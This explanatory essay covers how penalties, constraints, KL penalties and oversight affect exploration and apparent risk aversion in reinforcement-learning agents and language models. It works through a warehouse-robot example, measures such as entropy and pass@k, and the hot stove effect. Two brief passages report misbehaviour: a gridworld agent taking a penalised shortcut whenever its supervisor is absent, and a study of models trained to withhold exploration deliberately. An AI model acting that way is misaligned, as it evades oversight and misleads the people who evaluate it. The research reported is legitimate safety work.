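# How constraints, penalties and oversight in training shape exploration and risk-taking in learned agents

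## How a trained agent explores, and what can limit it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number that scores the result. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use this method to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models, for instance to improve the language models' mathematics or programming. The agent has to find the right action among the ones it tries, because nobody shows it which action is right.

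An agent's exploration can be dangerous or expensive, so developers restrict it. They subtract points for accidents, forbid some actions, keep the agent close to behaviour they already trust, or have a person approve its actions. These restrictions change what the agent tries and therefore what it can learn.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a warehouse. The long route takes 14 steps over flat floor, and the short one takes 6 steps along a narrow ledge, where the robot may fall off. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1, the same values that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses in its miniature test worlds for safety problems. These points are the *reward*. One complete attempt is a *rollout*, and its total points are its *return*. The return is 36 for the long route, 44 for a successful crossing of the ledge,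 and −3 for a fall at the third step.

The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick its actions. Barto defines it in *Reinforcement Learning* as a function that gives every possible action a probability in every state. In current systems, this function is usually a neural network. A language model fits the same description. The state is the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and a rollout is a whole answer.

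At first the robot is clumsy and falls on half its crossings, so crossing the ledge earns an average of 20.5 points, compared with 36 for the long route. With practice, it would fall once in fifty crossings, and the ledge would earn about 43. But the robot can only estimate the ledge's value from the rollouts it has made, and those favour the long route. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that an agent that always takes the action with the best record so far may never discover that an action with a poor record is better.

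Exploration means trying actions whose value the learner does not yet know well, and the robot loses points while doing so. Each clumsy crossing loses 15.5 points on average, and each skilled one gains about 7. If the robot made 100 clumsy crossings before becoming skilled, it would lose 1,550 points and need about 220 further deliveries to recover them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many deliveries remain and whether a fall does any harm beyond the lost points.

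### The agent as the source of its own data

*Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) distinguishes on-policy methods, which update the same policy that generated the experience, from off-policy methods, which use a separate policy to generate it. If a robot trained on-policy stops walking along a ledge, it also stops receiving data about the ledge, whereas a robot trained off-policy could keep learning from another robot's crossings.

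On-policy data does have an advantage, though. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematical language model of that name, compares two ways of training a small model on its own correct answers. One used answers from the model as it was at the start, and the other used answers from the model as it changed during training. The two methods did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later, once the changed model's answers had drifted away from the original ones.

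An agent that explores by sampling from its current policy is limited to behavior that the policy can already produce. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this limit for language models, along with methods that get around it by using expert demonstrations or written criticism. The problem is worse for long tasks. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning. For example, if each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, a 20-step solution has about a 36% chance of being entirely right, and a 100-step solution about 0.6%.

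### How training raises and lowers probabilities

Policy-gradient methods, which dominate language-model training, let the policy act and then compare each result with the policy's average result. The difference is the *advantage*. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with a negative one.

If the clumsy robot chooses the ledge on one rollout in ten, its average return is 34.45. A trip by the long route returns 1.55 more than that average, a successful crossing 9.55 more, and a fall 37.45 less. On balance, the updates make the robot less likely to choose the ledge, so it gets less practice at crossing and stays clumsy. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, describes the same problem in a language model. Rewards keep raising the probability of the word "wedding", while a higher-reward sentence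 about a different party never appears in training, so nothing reinforces it.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known policy-gradient method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the policy on them. In each round, a technique called *clipping* removes any gain in the training objective from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value. With the fraction at 20%, an action that had a probability of 10% gains nothing from being pushed past 12%. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same method without any such limit averaged −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up far worse than random. Clipping improved learning on these tasks by restricting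 how fast the policy changes within a round, and it does not restrict where the policy can end up after many rounds.

An agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) explores only by sampling actions from the latest version of its own policy, according to OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization*. The policy usually becomes less random during training, because the updates push it towards rewards it has already found. It may then get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves its behaviour although a larger one would. One remedy, optional in the original PPO paper, is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out.

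*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt at a prompt with the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers to each question, scored them, subtracted the group's mean from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and four of the 64 are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of nearly 4 and each wrong one about −0.26, so rare successes are weighted heavily. But if all 64 score the same, every advantage is zero and the rewards on that question give training no direction. For a model that solves a question once in a thousand tries, this happens in about 94% of groups. *RePO* (2025) aims to fix this weakness.

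### Four kinds of pressure

A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the reward when a specified event occurs. If each fall is penalised by 30 points, the ledge averages 5.5 for the clumsy robot and about 42.5 for the practised one. The ledge is still the better route for the practised robot, but for the clumsy robot it now averages 30.5 points less than the long route, up from 15.5 without the penalty. Only a penalty above roughly 350 points would make the long route better for the practised robot. Smaller penalties leave the best policy unchanged but make it harder to find.

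Scoring a language model's wrong answers −1 instead of 0, the obvious penalty, may have no effect under GRPO. If the only other possible score is 1, the change shifts the mean and increases the standard deviation so that the advantages stay exactly the same. The penalty starts to have an effect when there is a third outcome, such as "I don't know" with a score of 0.

A *hard constraint* is a limit that the policy must satisfy however much reward it gives up, whereas enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. It might be a barrier across the ledge for the warehouse robot, or a sealed computer with no network connection for a language model that writes and runs code. Leike and colleagues include a world in which a robot that is not waterproof crosses an island and must stay out of the water *during learning* as well as afterwards. A limit that applied only to the finished policy would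 let a robot break it while practising, in a simulator or over a net. The choice between a penalty and a constraint is sometimes just practical. Schulman and colleagues recount that PPO's predecessor used a hard constraint to limit its updates because no single penalty size worked well across problems.

A *closeness penalty* penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The distance is usually measured by KL divergence, so most papers call it a "KL penalty"; *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04. The penalty does not depend on what an action leads to. If the robot's reference policy imitates human drivers who all went the long way round, the robot loses points for stepping onto the ledge even when it crosses successfully. PPO's clipping is similar but measures change from the previous round's policy, so many small changes can add up to a large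 one. With a fixed reference, the penalty grows as the model moves further away. The standard form of GRPO includes the closeness penalty, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, leaves it out.

*Oversight* means that a person or another system judges, blocks or interrupts the agent's actions. An attendant might stop the robot at the edge, or a reviewer might approve each command that a coding model proposes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes teachers who advise when the learner asks and teachers who step in without being asked. The teacher may be a human or a simple controller, and need not be an expert in the task. Oversight often reaches the learner as a penalty or a block, but the overseer decides case by case and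 can be mistaken or absent. In one of Leike and colleagues' worlds, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is there half the time and the agent can observe when, so the policy with the highest reward takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent.

García and Fernández sort safety methods by whether they change what the agent optimises or how it explores. They add that these categories overlap, because changing what the agent optimises also changes how it explores. The robot's 30-point penalty, for example, changes both.

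### Less exploration, uniform behaviour, risk aversion

When people say that training made an agent "conservative" because it keeps doing the same cautious thing, they could mean any of three separate conditions. The agent may have explored little during training, it may behave uniformly in use, or it may be averse to risk, preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average when it knows both.

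An agent can explore widely in training and still end up with behaviour that varies little. Leike and colleagues trained an agent that began with entirely random actions and reduced the random share to 1% over 900,000 steps. *Stochastic Policies Deterministic Minds* describes another common practice, in which developers keep a policy random throughout training but have it always pick the most probable action in use. Neither procedure favours safe outcomes over risky ones.

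Exploration can be restricted even when a robot's behaviour is varied and it is indifferent to risk. For example, a barrier could block the ledge while the long route runs through a wide hall with many equally short paths. With an entropy bonus, the robot would keep choosing among those paths at random, both during and after training, but it would learn nothing about the ledge.

An example by Heger, reproduced by García and Fernández, isolates risk aversion. One policy has an average return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while the other has an average and a worst case of 310 (leaving out a small term added to all four figures). All the probabilities are known, so the agent has nothing to learn by exploring. An agent that maximises the average picks the first policy, and an agent that maximises the worst case picks the second. If several routes all guaranteed 310, the second agent could vary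 its choice among them as freely as any other agent.

The clumsy robot on the long route fits none of the three exactly. It keeps off the ledge because 20.5 is less than 36, and any risk-neutral agent would make the same comparison. The neutral word for this is *avoidance*, which means that the robot seldom chooses the action, whatever the cause. Someone who watches only the trained robot cannot tell whether it fell often during training, met a barrier or is risk-averse.

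The three conditions affect one another. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model with a risk-seeking objective raised the share of mathematics problems it solved at least once in several attempts, without lowering its single-attempt accuracy.

### What a restriction takes away

A restriction may remove only bad actions, or it may also remove the attempts from which the agent would have learned better ones. If the ledge is crumbling and would drop half of all robots however well they walked, the barrier doesn't lower the robot's score. If the robots fell because they were clumsy and would have improved with practice, the barrier lowers the score by about 7 points on every later delivery. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on because the robot's first few dozen crossings look the same in both.

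Restricting exploration can sometimes help an agent learn. García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random wastes much of its time in irrelevant regions, and that a teacher's examples can lead it to the relevant ones from the start. Curriculum learning narrows the search by ordering problems from easy to hard, so that the agent spends its attempts on problems it has some chance of solving.

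It is less clear how much language models explore in the first place, and so how much exploration constraints could take away. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the majority vote among several answers more accurate but did not raise the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. The training seems mostly to have made good answers more frequent where the model could already produce them, an effect other researchers call sharpening. The run used both on-policy sampling and a closeness penalty, and the result alone does not show how much each contributed. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that getting past sharpening requires deliberately rewarding novel and diverse behaviour, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which older exploration techniques will work at the scale of modern language models.

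## Measuring exploration and risk-taking

The evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens language models comes from one measure, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in several tries. Counting the same model's different phrasings, or its different wrong answers, could give the opposite impression. Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a constraint made an agent cautious only because they are measuring different things.

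### Entropy of the policy

Entropy is a convenient measure because a training program can compute it directly from the policy's probabilities. In a state s it is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all the actions. It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A warehouse robot that takes the ledge on one rollout in ten has an entropy of 0.33 at the fork between the two routes. A robot that tosses a coin there has 0.69.

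*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines a language model's policy entropy as the entropy of its choice of each *token* (a word or a piece of one), averaged over each response and then over many prompts and responses. This average doesn't distinguish choices of wording from choices of method. A 100-token answer with ten fifty-fifty choices between "so" and "thus", and no other uncertainty, has an average entropy of about 0.07 nats. An answer of the same length with a single fifty-fifty choice, between two methods of proof, has a tenth of that, even though the two methods differ more than "so" and "thus" do.

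Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, add that correctness is a property of the whole answer, so a model can choose freely among plausible tokens that all lead to wrong answers. Sequence entropy applies the same formula to complete answers, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Since there are far more wrong answers than right ones, raising sequence entropy tends to produce a wider range of errors.

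Their alternative, *effective entropy*, keeps only the terms of the sum that belong to correct answers. They acknowledge that this measure mixes accuracy with variety. A model that gives one correct solution 30% of the time and is otherwise wrong has an effective entropy of 0.36, while a model that gives two different correct solutions, each 5% of the time, has only 0.30. A rise in effective entropy may therefore mean that a model gives its most common correct solution more often.

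In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that ordinary token entropy closely followed the diversity of the model's responses but was a much poorer guide to performance. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, and between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks.

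Successful learning also lowers entropy. A robot that has practised both routes thoroughly should take the ledge nearly every time, so its entropy at the fork should be close to zero. A robot that gave up on the ledge after three falls has the same entropy. Telling the two apart requires a record of what each robot tried during training.

### Where the agent goes

Random actions may not take an agent anywhere new. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) illustrates this with a problem called "deep sea". An agent descends through a grid of N rows, moving left or right at each step, and reaches a chest containing either treasure or a bomb only if it goes right every time. An agent that chooses at random has the highest possible policy entropy and needs 2^N attempts on average to reach the chest. With 50 rows, that is about 1.1 quadrillion attempts, compared with about 25 for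 an agent that deliberately heads right and remembers which action worked in each cell.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) turns this problem into a test. The score is the percentage of runs in which the agent's average regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, drops below 0.9 in fewer than 2^N attempts. A high score is direct evidence that the agent can explore over many steps, at least in a grid designed to test this.

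For other environments, researchers can measure how evenly an agent spreads its time over the states. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, first define the share of visits that a policy π makes to each state:

d(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s at step t | π).

The entropy of the visited states is −Σ d(s) ln d(s), where d(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, with later steps weighted less by a discount factor γ just below 1. State entropy can differ greatly from policy entropy. A robot that always sweeps the warehouse aisle by aisle in the same order has zero policy entropy but high state entropy, while one that moves at random around the loading bay has high policy entropy but low state entropy.

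The simplest measure of *coverage* is the fraction of states the agent has visited. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) places several versions of coverage in one mathematical family, including entropy, weighted averages and a worst case. The worst case is useful for studying constraints because it depends on the states the agent has visited least. If a barrier keeps a robot off a ledge in a large warehouse, the robot's average coverage barely changes, but its worst-case coverage falls to zero.

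One visit may teach the agent very little, though. A robot that fell on its third step along the ledge has covered the first few squares but has not learned how much reward a skilled crossing would bring.

Random noise is a harder problem for all these measures. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) examines agents that are rewarded for encountering things they cannot predict. If a maze contains a television that changes channel at random whenever the agent acts, even a perfect model of the maze cannot predict the next picture, so the reward never runs out and the agent has a reason to keep watching.

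*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an experiment in a grid world where a source of random numbers in one room raised the number of states to 371. An agent trained with PPO plus a novelty bonus covered 91% of the states, while an agent trained to reach a specified goal covered 36%. But the novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal, and the noise reduced its success rate slightly more (by about 11%, against 8%). Ranking the two agents by coverage would therefore have favored the one that the noise distracted more.

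### Different answers, different words, different meanings

A language model can produce too many different texts for coverage to be a useful measure, so counting different final answers is more practical. The measure *diff@k* is the number of different answers among k attempts at a question. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) treats mathematically equivalent answers as the same and finds that even a large sample contains fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

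A count of distinct answers ignores how the model reached them, so two unrelated proofs of the same result count once. It also counts a new wrong answer as much as a new correct one. When Song and colleagues rewarded models simply for giving rarely seen answers, the models solved more of the training questions but did not consistently do better on the test questions. They hypothesise that going back to wrong answers hurts generalisation.

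Their paper also separates exploration during training from diversity in use, which researchers often measure with the same metrics. To measure exploration, they counted the different answers a model gave over the whole of training and did the same for an equal number of answers from the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning. For example, if a model attempted a question 8 times in each of 10 passes through the data, they compared those 80 attempts with 80 by the base model. The models in training gave fewer different answers, even to questions they had not yet solved. Measuring only the finished model would not have shown when this loss happened.

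Open-ended writing has no final answer to count. The older, lexical measure of its diversity divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number. This measure rates "The ledge is faster" and "the short route takes less time" as highly diverse, although they make the same point. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless.

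Shypula and colleagues measured how much model-written programs differed in meaning by running them. They gave models 108 prompts that specified a program's input but left its purpose open, and ran every program on the same test inputs. A program was valid if it ran without errors and always produced an output. Two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on every test. *Effective semantic diversity* is the number of distinct meanings among the valid programs divided by the total number of programs generated.

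Suppose a model writes ten programs, of which two work and do different things. Its effective diversity is 2/10, or 0.2. Another model also writes ten programs, of which eight work, but those eight show only three different behaviours. It scores 0.3, although its working programs are much more repetitive. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Training on human preferences made the valid programs less varied, but it produced so many more of them that effective diversity rose. Whether such training reduces diversity therefore depends on whether the user wants variety per program generated or per working program.

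They also use a pairwise version, which averages a distance of 0 or 1 over all pairs of programs. In the formula for code, a working program paired with a broken one has a distance of 1. Five identical working programs and five broken ones therefore score 0.56, while ten identical working programs score 0, so readers need to know the share of programs that work to interpret a pairwise score for code.

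### Pass@k

The most common measure for mathematics and programming is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number of answers n, count the c correct ones, and compute

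pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random selection of k answers contains no correct one.

With 2 correct answers in 10, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Calculating pass@5 directly from the observed success rate of 0.2, as 1 − 0.8^5, gives only 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Its result is too low on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

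The formula assumes that the n answers are independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on the reliability and security of code-writing agents, criticises evaluations that set n to the number of test cases for a single program. A program that passes only one of ten tests is still incorrect, but the formula would then treat it as one correct program in ten attempts.

Pass@k also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are when it generates text. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If training has concentrated a model's probability on fewer outputs, some of its apparent loss at large k may disappear at a higher temperature, so a fair comparison of constrained and unconstrained models requires tuning the temperature for each.

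Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, interpret pass@1 as a measure of exploitation and pass@k at large k as a measure of exploration. Pass@k at large k directly measures the diversity of correct answers from a finished model. It can show that training has made some correct answers very rare, but not which answers the model tried during training.

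The choice of k can reverse a ranking. The table compares three imaginary models.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: always solves 60% of problems, never the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Broad: solves each problem 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guessing: picks at random from 30 possible answers | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

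The narrow model is twice as good as the broad one for a user who asks once, but worse for a user who can check three answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve from k = 1 to k = 256, and subtracting the base model's pass@256 from the trained model's. A negative difference means training has reduced the number of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts.

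Relying on large k can mislead. The guessing model has no mathematical ability, yet it overtakes the narrow model at 28 attempts. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*, found a real case of this in a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model got every problem right at least once.

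Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At τ = 0.2, the broad model scores 1, the narrow model 0.6 and the guessing model 0. At τ = 0.5, only the narrow model scores above 0. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights k(1−τ)^(k−1). As k grows, the weight concentrates on very low values of τ, and at k = 256 half of it falls below 0.3%. On a harder version of the probability problems, the base model scored well at thresholds below 1%, but its score fell sharply at 2.5%.

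The right limit on k in pass@k depends on how easy the answer is to guess. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests keeping k between 2 and 32 to limit the influence of lucky guesses. An upper limit of 32 is too high when there are only 30 possible answers. But random guessing would almost never produce a program that passes a demanding set of tests, so even pass@256 can be informative there.

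### Measures of risk

The most direct way to measure risk of harm is to count violations, which are the events that a constraint or penalty is meant to prevent. The total during training measures the risk of learning, and the rate afterwards measures the risk of using the trained agent. A robot that learns to cross the ledge through 100 clumsy attempts falls about 50 times, and then perhaps once in 50 crossings when it is skilled. A robot trained behind a barrier never falls. The 50 falls during training matter as much as any later ones if they damage the robot, but only the later rate matters if training takes place in a simulator.

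The rate also needs a suitable denominator. Suppose a robot takes the ledge on 10% of its rollouts and falls on half its crossings, so 5% of its rollouts end in a fall. If that figure drops to 0.5%, the robot may now be falling on only 5% of its crossings, or it may be taking the ledge on only 1% of its rollouts. Reporting falls per crossing as well as per rollout distinguishes these cases. An agent that does nothing commits no violations, so the count is meaningless without a measure of the work done.

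Economists measure attitudes to risk by offering choices whose odds the subject knows. In an investment task, the subject receives an endowment and decides what share of it to put into a gamble. If the gamble returns two and a half times the stake with probability one half, and nothing otherwise, the average return is 1.25 times the stake. A risk-neutral agent would therefore invest everything, and a smaller share suggests risk aversion. A risk-seeking agent would also invest everything, so the task can't distinguish risk seeking from risk neutrality. A low share can also come from misjudging the odds or from a habit of splitting things evenly, so a language model's low share may not reflect risk aversion.

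A *certainty equivalent* avoids that ceiling. It is the sure amount that the subject considers as good as the gamble. In symbols, u(CE) is the average of u(X), where X is the gamble's outcome and u is the value that the subject places on each amount. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) gives the standard interpretation, in which a subject is risk-averse if the certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average, risk-neutral if they are equal, and risk-seeking if it is above. One of the paper's test questions offers a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, which averages $3,200. A model that prefers the certain $3,000 has a certainty equivalent of at most $3,000 for the gamble, so it counts as risk-averse on this question.

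One question is not enough to classify a subject as risk-averse or risk-seeking, because people tend to avoid gambles when a gain is likely and accept them when a gain is unlikely, and do the opposite with losses. The method of asking matters too. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths asked a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to state certainty equivalents for many gambles, and separately had it make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles with the same possible payoffs. The choices revealed finer gradations in its preferences than the stated amounts did.

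An experimenter could estimate the warehouse robot's certainty equivalent by shortening or lengthening the safe route until the robot switches. If a practised robot averages 43 points on the ledge but switches to the safe route once that route earns 40, its certainty equivalent is about 40 and it is mildly risk-averse. The test works only once the robot has learned how reliably it crosses the ledge, because before that its choice also reflects its estimate of the odds.

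*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) describes the outcomes themselves. It is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 0 to u = α,

where q(u) is the outcome that a share u of all results fall at or below. Consider a gamble that pays +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The worst 20% of outcomes consists of the 10% at −50 and another 10% at +10, so its average is −20. The worst 10% averages −50.

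The choice of α, the fraction of worst outcomes that the objective averages, can change which route looks safer, so the same agent can look bold or cautious without any change in what it knows about the routes. A practised robot earns 44 points on 98% of its ledge crossings and −3 on the other 2%, while the long route across the flat floor always earns 36. The worst 20% of ledge crossings average about 39 points, so an agent that maximises the average of its worst 20% of outcomes takes the ledge. The worst 5% average about 25, so an agent that maximises the average of its worst 5% stays on the floor.

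Estimating CVaR takes a lot of data because it depends only on the worst outcomes. If an accident happens once in 1,000 rollouts, a sample of 100 rollouts will miss it about 90% of the time, and the estimate will then leave it out.

### What a causal claim needs

If a robot trained with a penalty has low entropy, poor coverage and few falls, those measurements alone do not show that the penalty was the cause. To establish that, researchers need to compare the robot with one trained the same way but without the penalty, starting from the same policy and given the same amount of experience.

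Jin and colleagues compared a model trained with an adjustable entropy bonus, which kept its entropy near the starting level, with one trained without the bonus. On a set of competition problems, the first model kept improving and ended up ahead, while the second improved quickly and then levelled off. This is better evidence that the loss of entropy limited the second model's improvement than any correlation between entropy and accuracy.

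Such comparisons can be confounded by differences in the amount of training data. Zhu, Xia and colleagues compared full reinforcement learning with versions that learned only from correct answers or only from incorrect ones. As they point out, each partial version learned from fewer answers per batch, so the amount of training data changed along with the kind of feedback. Similarly, if a barrier or an overseer ends rollouts early, the constrained agent collects fewer steps of experience from the same number of rollouts.

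Both kinds of training also need several *seeds*, the numbers that start a program's random choices, because chance events early in training can make otherwise identical runs diverge. Song and colleagues ran each of their main experiments with three seeds. If a constraint had no effect, all the constrained runs would still fall below all the unconstrained ones by chance once in 20 times with three runs per condition, and once in 252 times with five.

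After establishing a reliable difference in exploration, the experimenter still has to find out whether the agent would have done better with the action it didn't try. For the robot, removing the barrier and measuring a few crossings gives the wrong answer, because an unpractised robot still does better on the long route. The experimenter has to let a copy of the robot practise crossing until it stops improving. For a language model, the experimenter can check whether the base model solves problems that the trained model no longer solves, as long as the answers are too hard to guess.

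*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that developers can train a model to deliberately withhold exploration, so we can't determine the cause of low exploration from the measurement alone.

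## Avoidance learned from bad early luck

Bad luck alone can make an agent explore too little, even if nobody penalises, blocks or supervises it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Denrell and March propose that this can come from ordinary learning, in which people repeat whatever has worked, although the usual explanation is character or culture.

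The argument has four premises:

1. The learner does not know what an option is worth and estimates it from results.
2. A few results can easily give an estimate that is too high or too low.
3. The learner chooses an option more often when its estimate is higher.
4. The learner gets new results only from the options it chooses.

A learner that underestimates an option mostly avoids it, so it gets few new results with which to correct the estimate. It corrects overestimates more readily because it keeps choosing those options. Across many learners, estimates are therefore too low on average.

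Suppose the warehouse robot falls on one ledge crossing in ten and doesn't improve with practice. A successful crossing earns 44 points and a fall earns −3, so the ledge averages 39.3 points, compared with 36 for the long route. The robot tries the ledge once and from then on takes whichever route has the better average so far. If it falls on the first crossing, the ledge's average is −3 and the robot never tries it again. Even after four successes, one fall brings the average down to 34.6. A fall on any of the first five crossings therefore makes the robot abandon the better route for good, and the chance of such a fall is 41%. Later runs of bad luck raise the total chance of abandoning the ledge to a little over half.

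Overestimates caused by good early luck don't last. A robot that falls on half its crossings may succeed on its first and overrate the ledge, but it will then keep crossing, and its first fall will usually correct the estimate.

### A model with two rounds of sampling

Early theories of the hot stove effect assumed that the learner abandons an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that choosing the option less often is enough to bias the learner's beliefs. This makes the theory more relevant to trained agents, whose policies usually give every action at least a small probability.

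In his main example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0. The learner draws two payoffs. If their average is positive, it draws ten more; otherwise it draws one more. Its final estimate is the plain average of all its draws.

If the first two payoffs average +1, they sum to 2. The ten further draws add nothing on average, so the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the expected final estimate is −2/3, because only one further draw dilutes them. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the expected average of the first two is 0.564 if it is positive and −0.564 if it is negative. The further draws shrink these to 0.094 and −0.376. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected final estimate overall is −0.141.

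Denrell's general formula for the expected final average is

E = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × exp(−c²k / 2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs and k is the number of first draws. The learner then makes h further draws if the first average is above a threshold c, and l if it is not. In the example c is 0, so the last factor is 1.

When c is 0, the bias is proportional to σ, and it is −0.705 for a standard deviation of 5. More variable payoffs push the first average further from the true mean in both directions, but later draws mostly cancel the upward errors and leave much of the downward ones. If several options have the same true mean, the most variable one therefore tends to look worst. After one try, a learner cannot underestimate an option whose payoff never varies.

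Denrell reports that the final average is negative in 58.7% of cases when the standard deviation is 1 and in 58.3% when it is 5. The difference must be simulation noise, since multiplying every payoff by five doesn't change the sign of any average. The true figure is about 58.5% in both cases. Higher variance makes the underestimates larger but not more common.

Stopping completely after a bad start is worse than drawing less. If the learner made no further draws, the formula would give −0.235 instead of −0.141.

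The result does not depend on the normal distribution. If the true mean is u, the first average is x and the learner then makes n further draws, the expected final average is

u + (x − u) × k/(k + n).

The fraction k/(k + n) is the weight of the first sample. When n increases with x, high first samples get less weight than low ones, so the average estimate across learners falls below u. Denrell proves this for any payoff distribution with a mean. For symmetric distributions with a single peak, he also proves that most learners end up underestimating u. The average bias remains if the learner gives more weight to recent payoffs, and it reverses if the learner samples more after bad results than after good ones.

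### Risk-neutral learners that avoid risk

The hot stove effect can make a learner look risk-averse even when it has no preference for safety. March (1996) demonstrated this in simulations, though some of them produced risk-seeking behaviour instead. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) developed the theory and showed that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same average and a symmetric distribution, even if it learns by an optimal policy. Trying an option that looks bad means giving up expected reward to learn more about it, so at some point it makes sense to stop, and some learners will stop because of bad luck.

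Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, found the same behaviour in simulated bees. Real bumblebees had made about 85% of their visits to flowers with a constant amount of nectar, even though flowers with a variable amount held just as much on average. The usual explanation was that each extra drop is worth less to a bee than the one before. Niv and colleagues left this out of their model and valued every drop equally. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve the bees' learning rules over 500 generations, selecting for the amount of nectar collected.

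Niv and colleagues then tested the evolved bees on two kinds of flower. One always held 0.5 microlitres of nectar, and the other held 1 microlitre half the time and nothing otherwise. The bees consistently preferred the constant flower. This preference could have been left over from their evolution, when the constant flower had also been the richer one. They therefore evolved new populations with two constant flowers, one richer than the other, and these bees also avoided variable flowers when they first encountered them.

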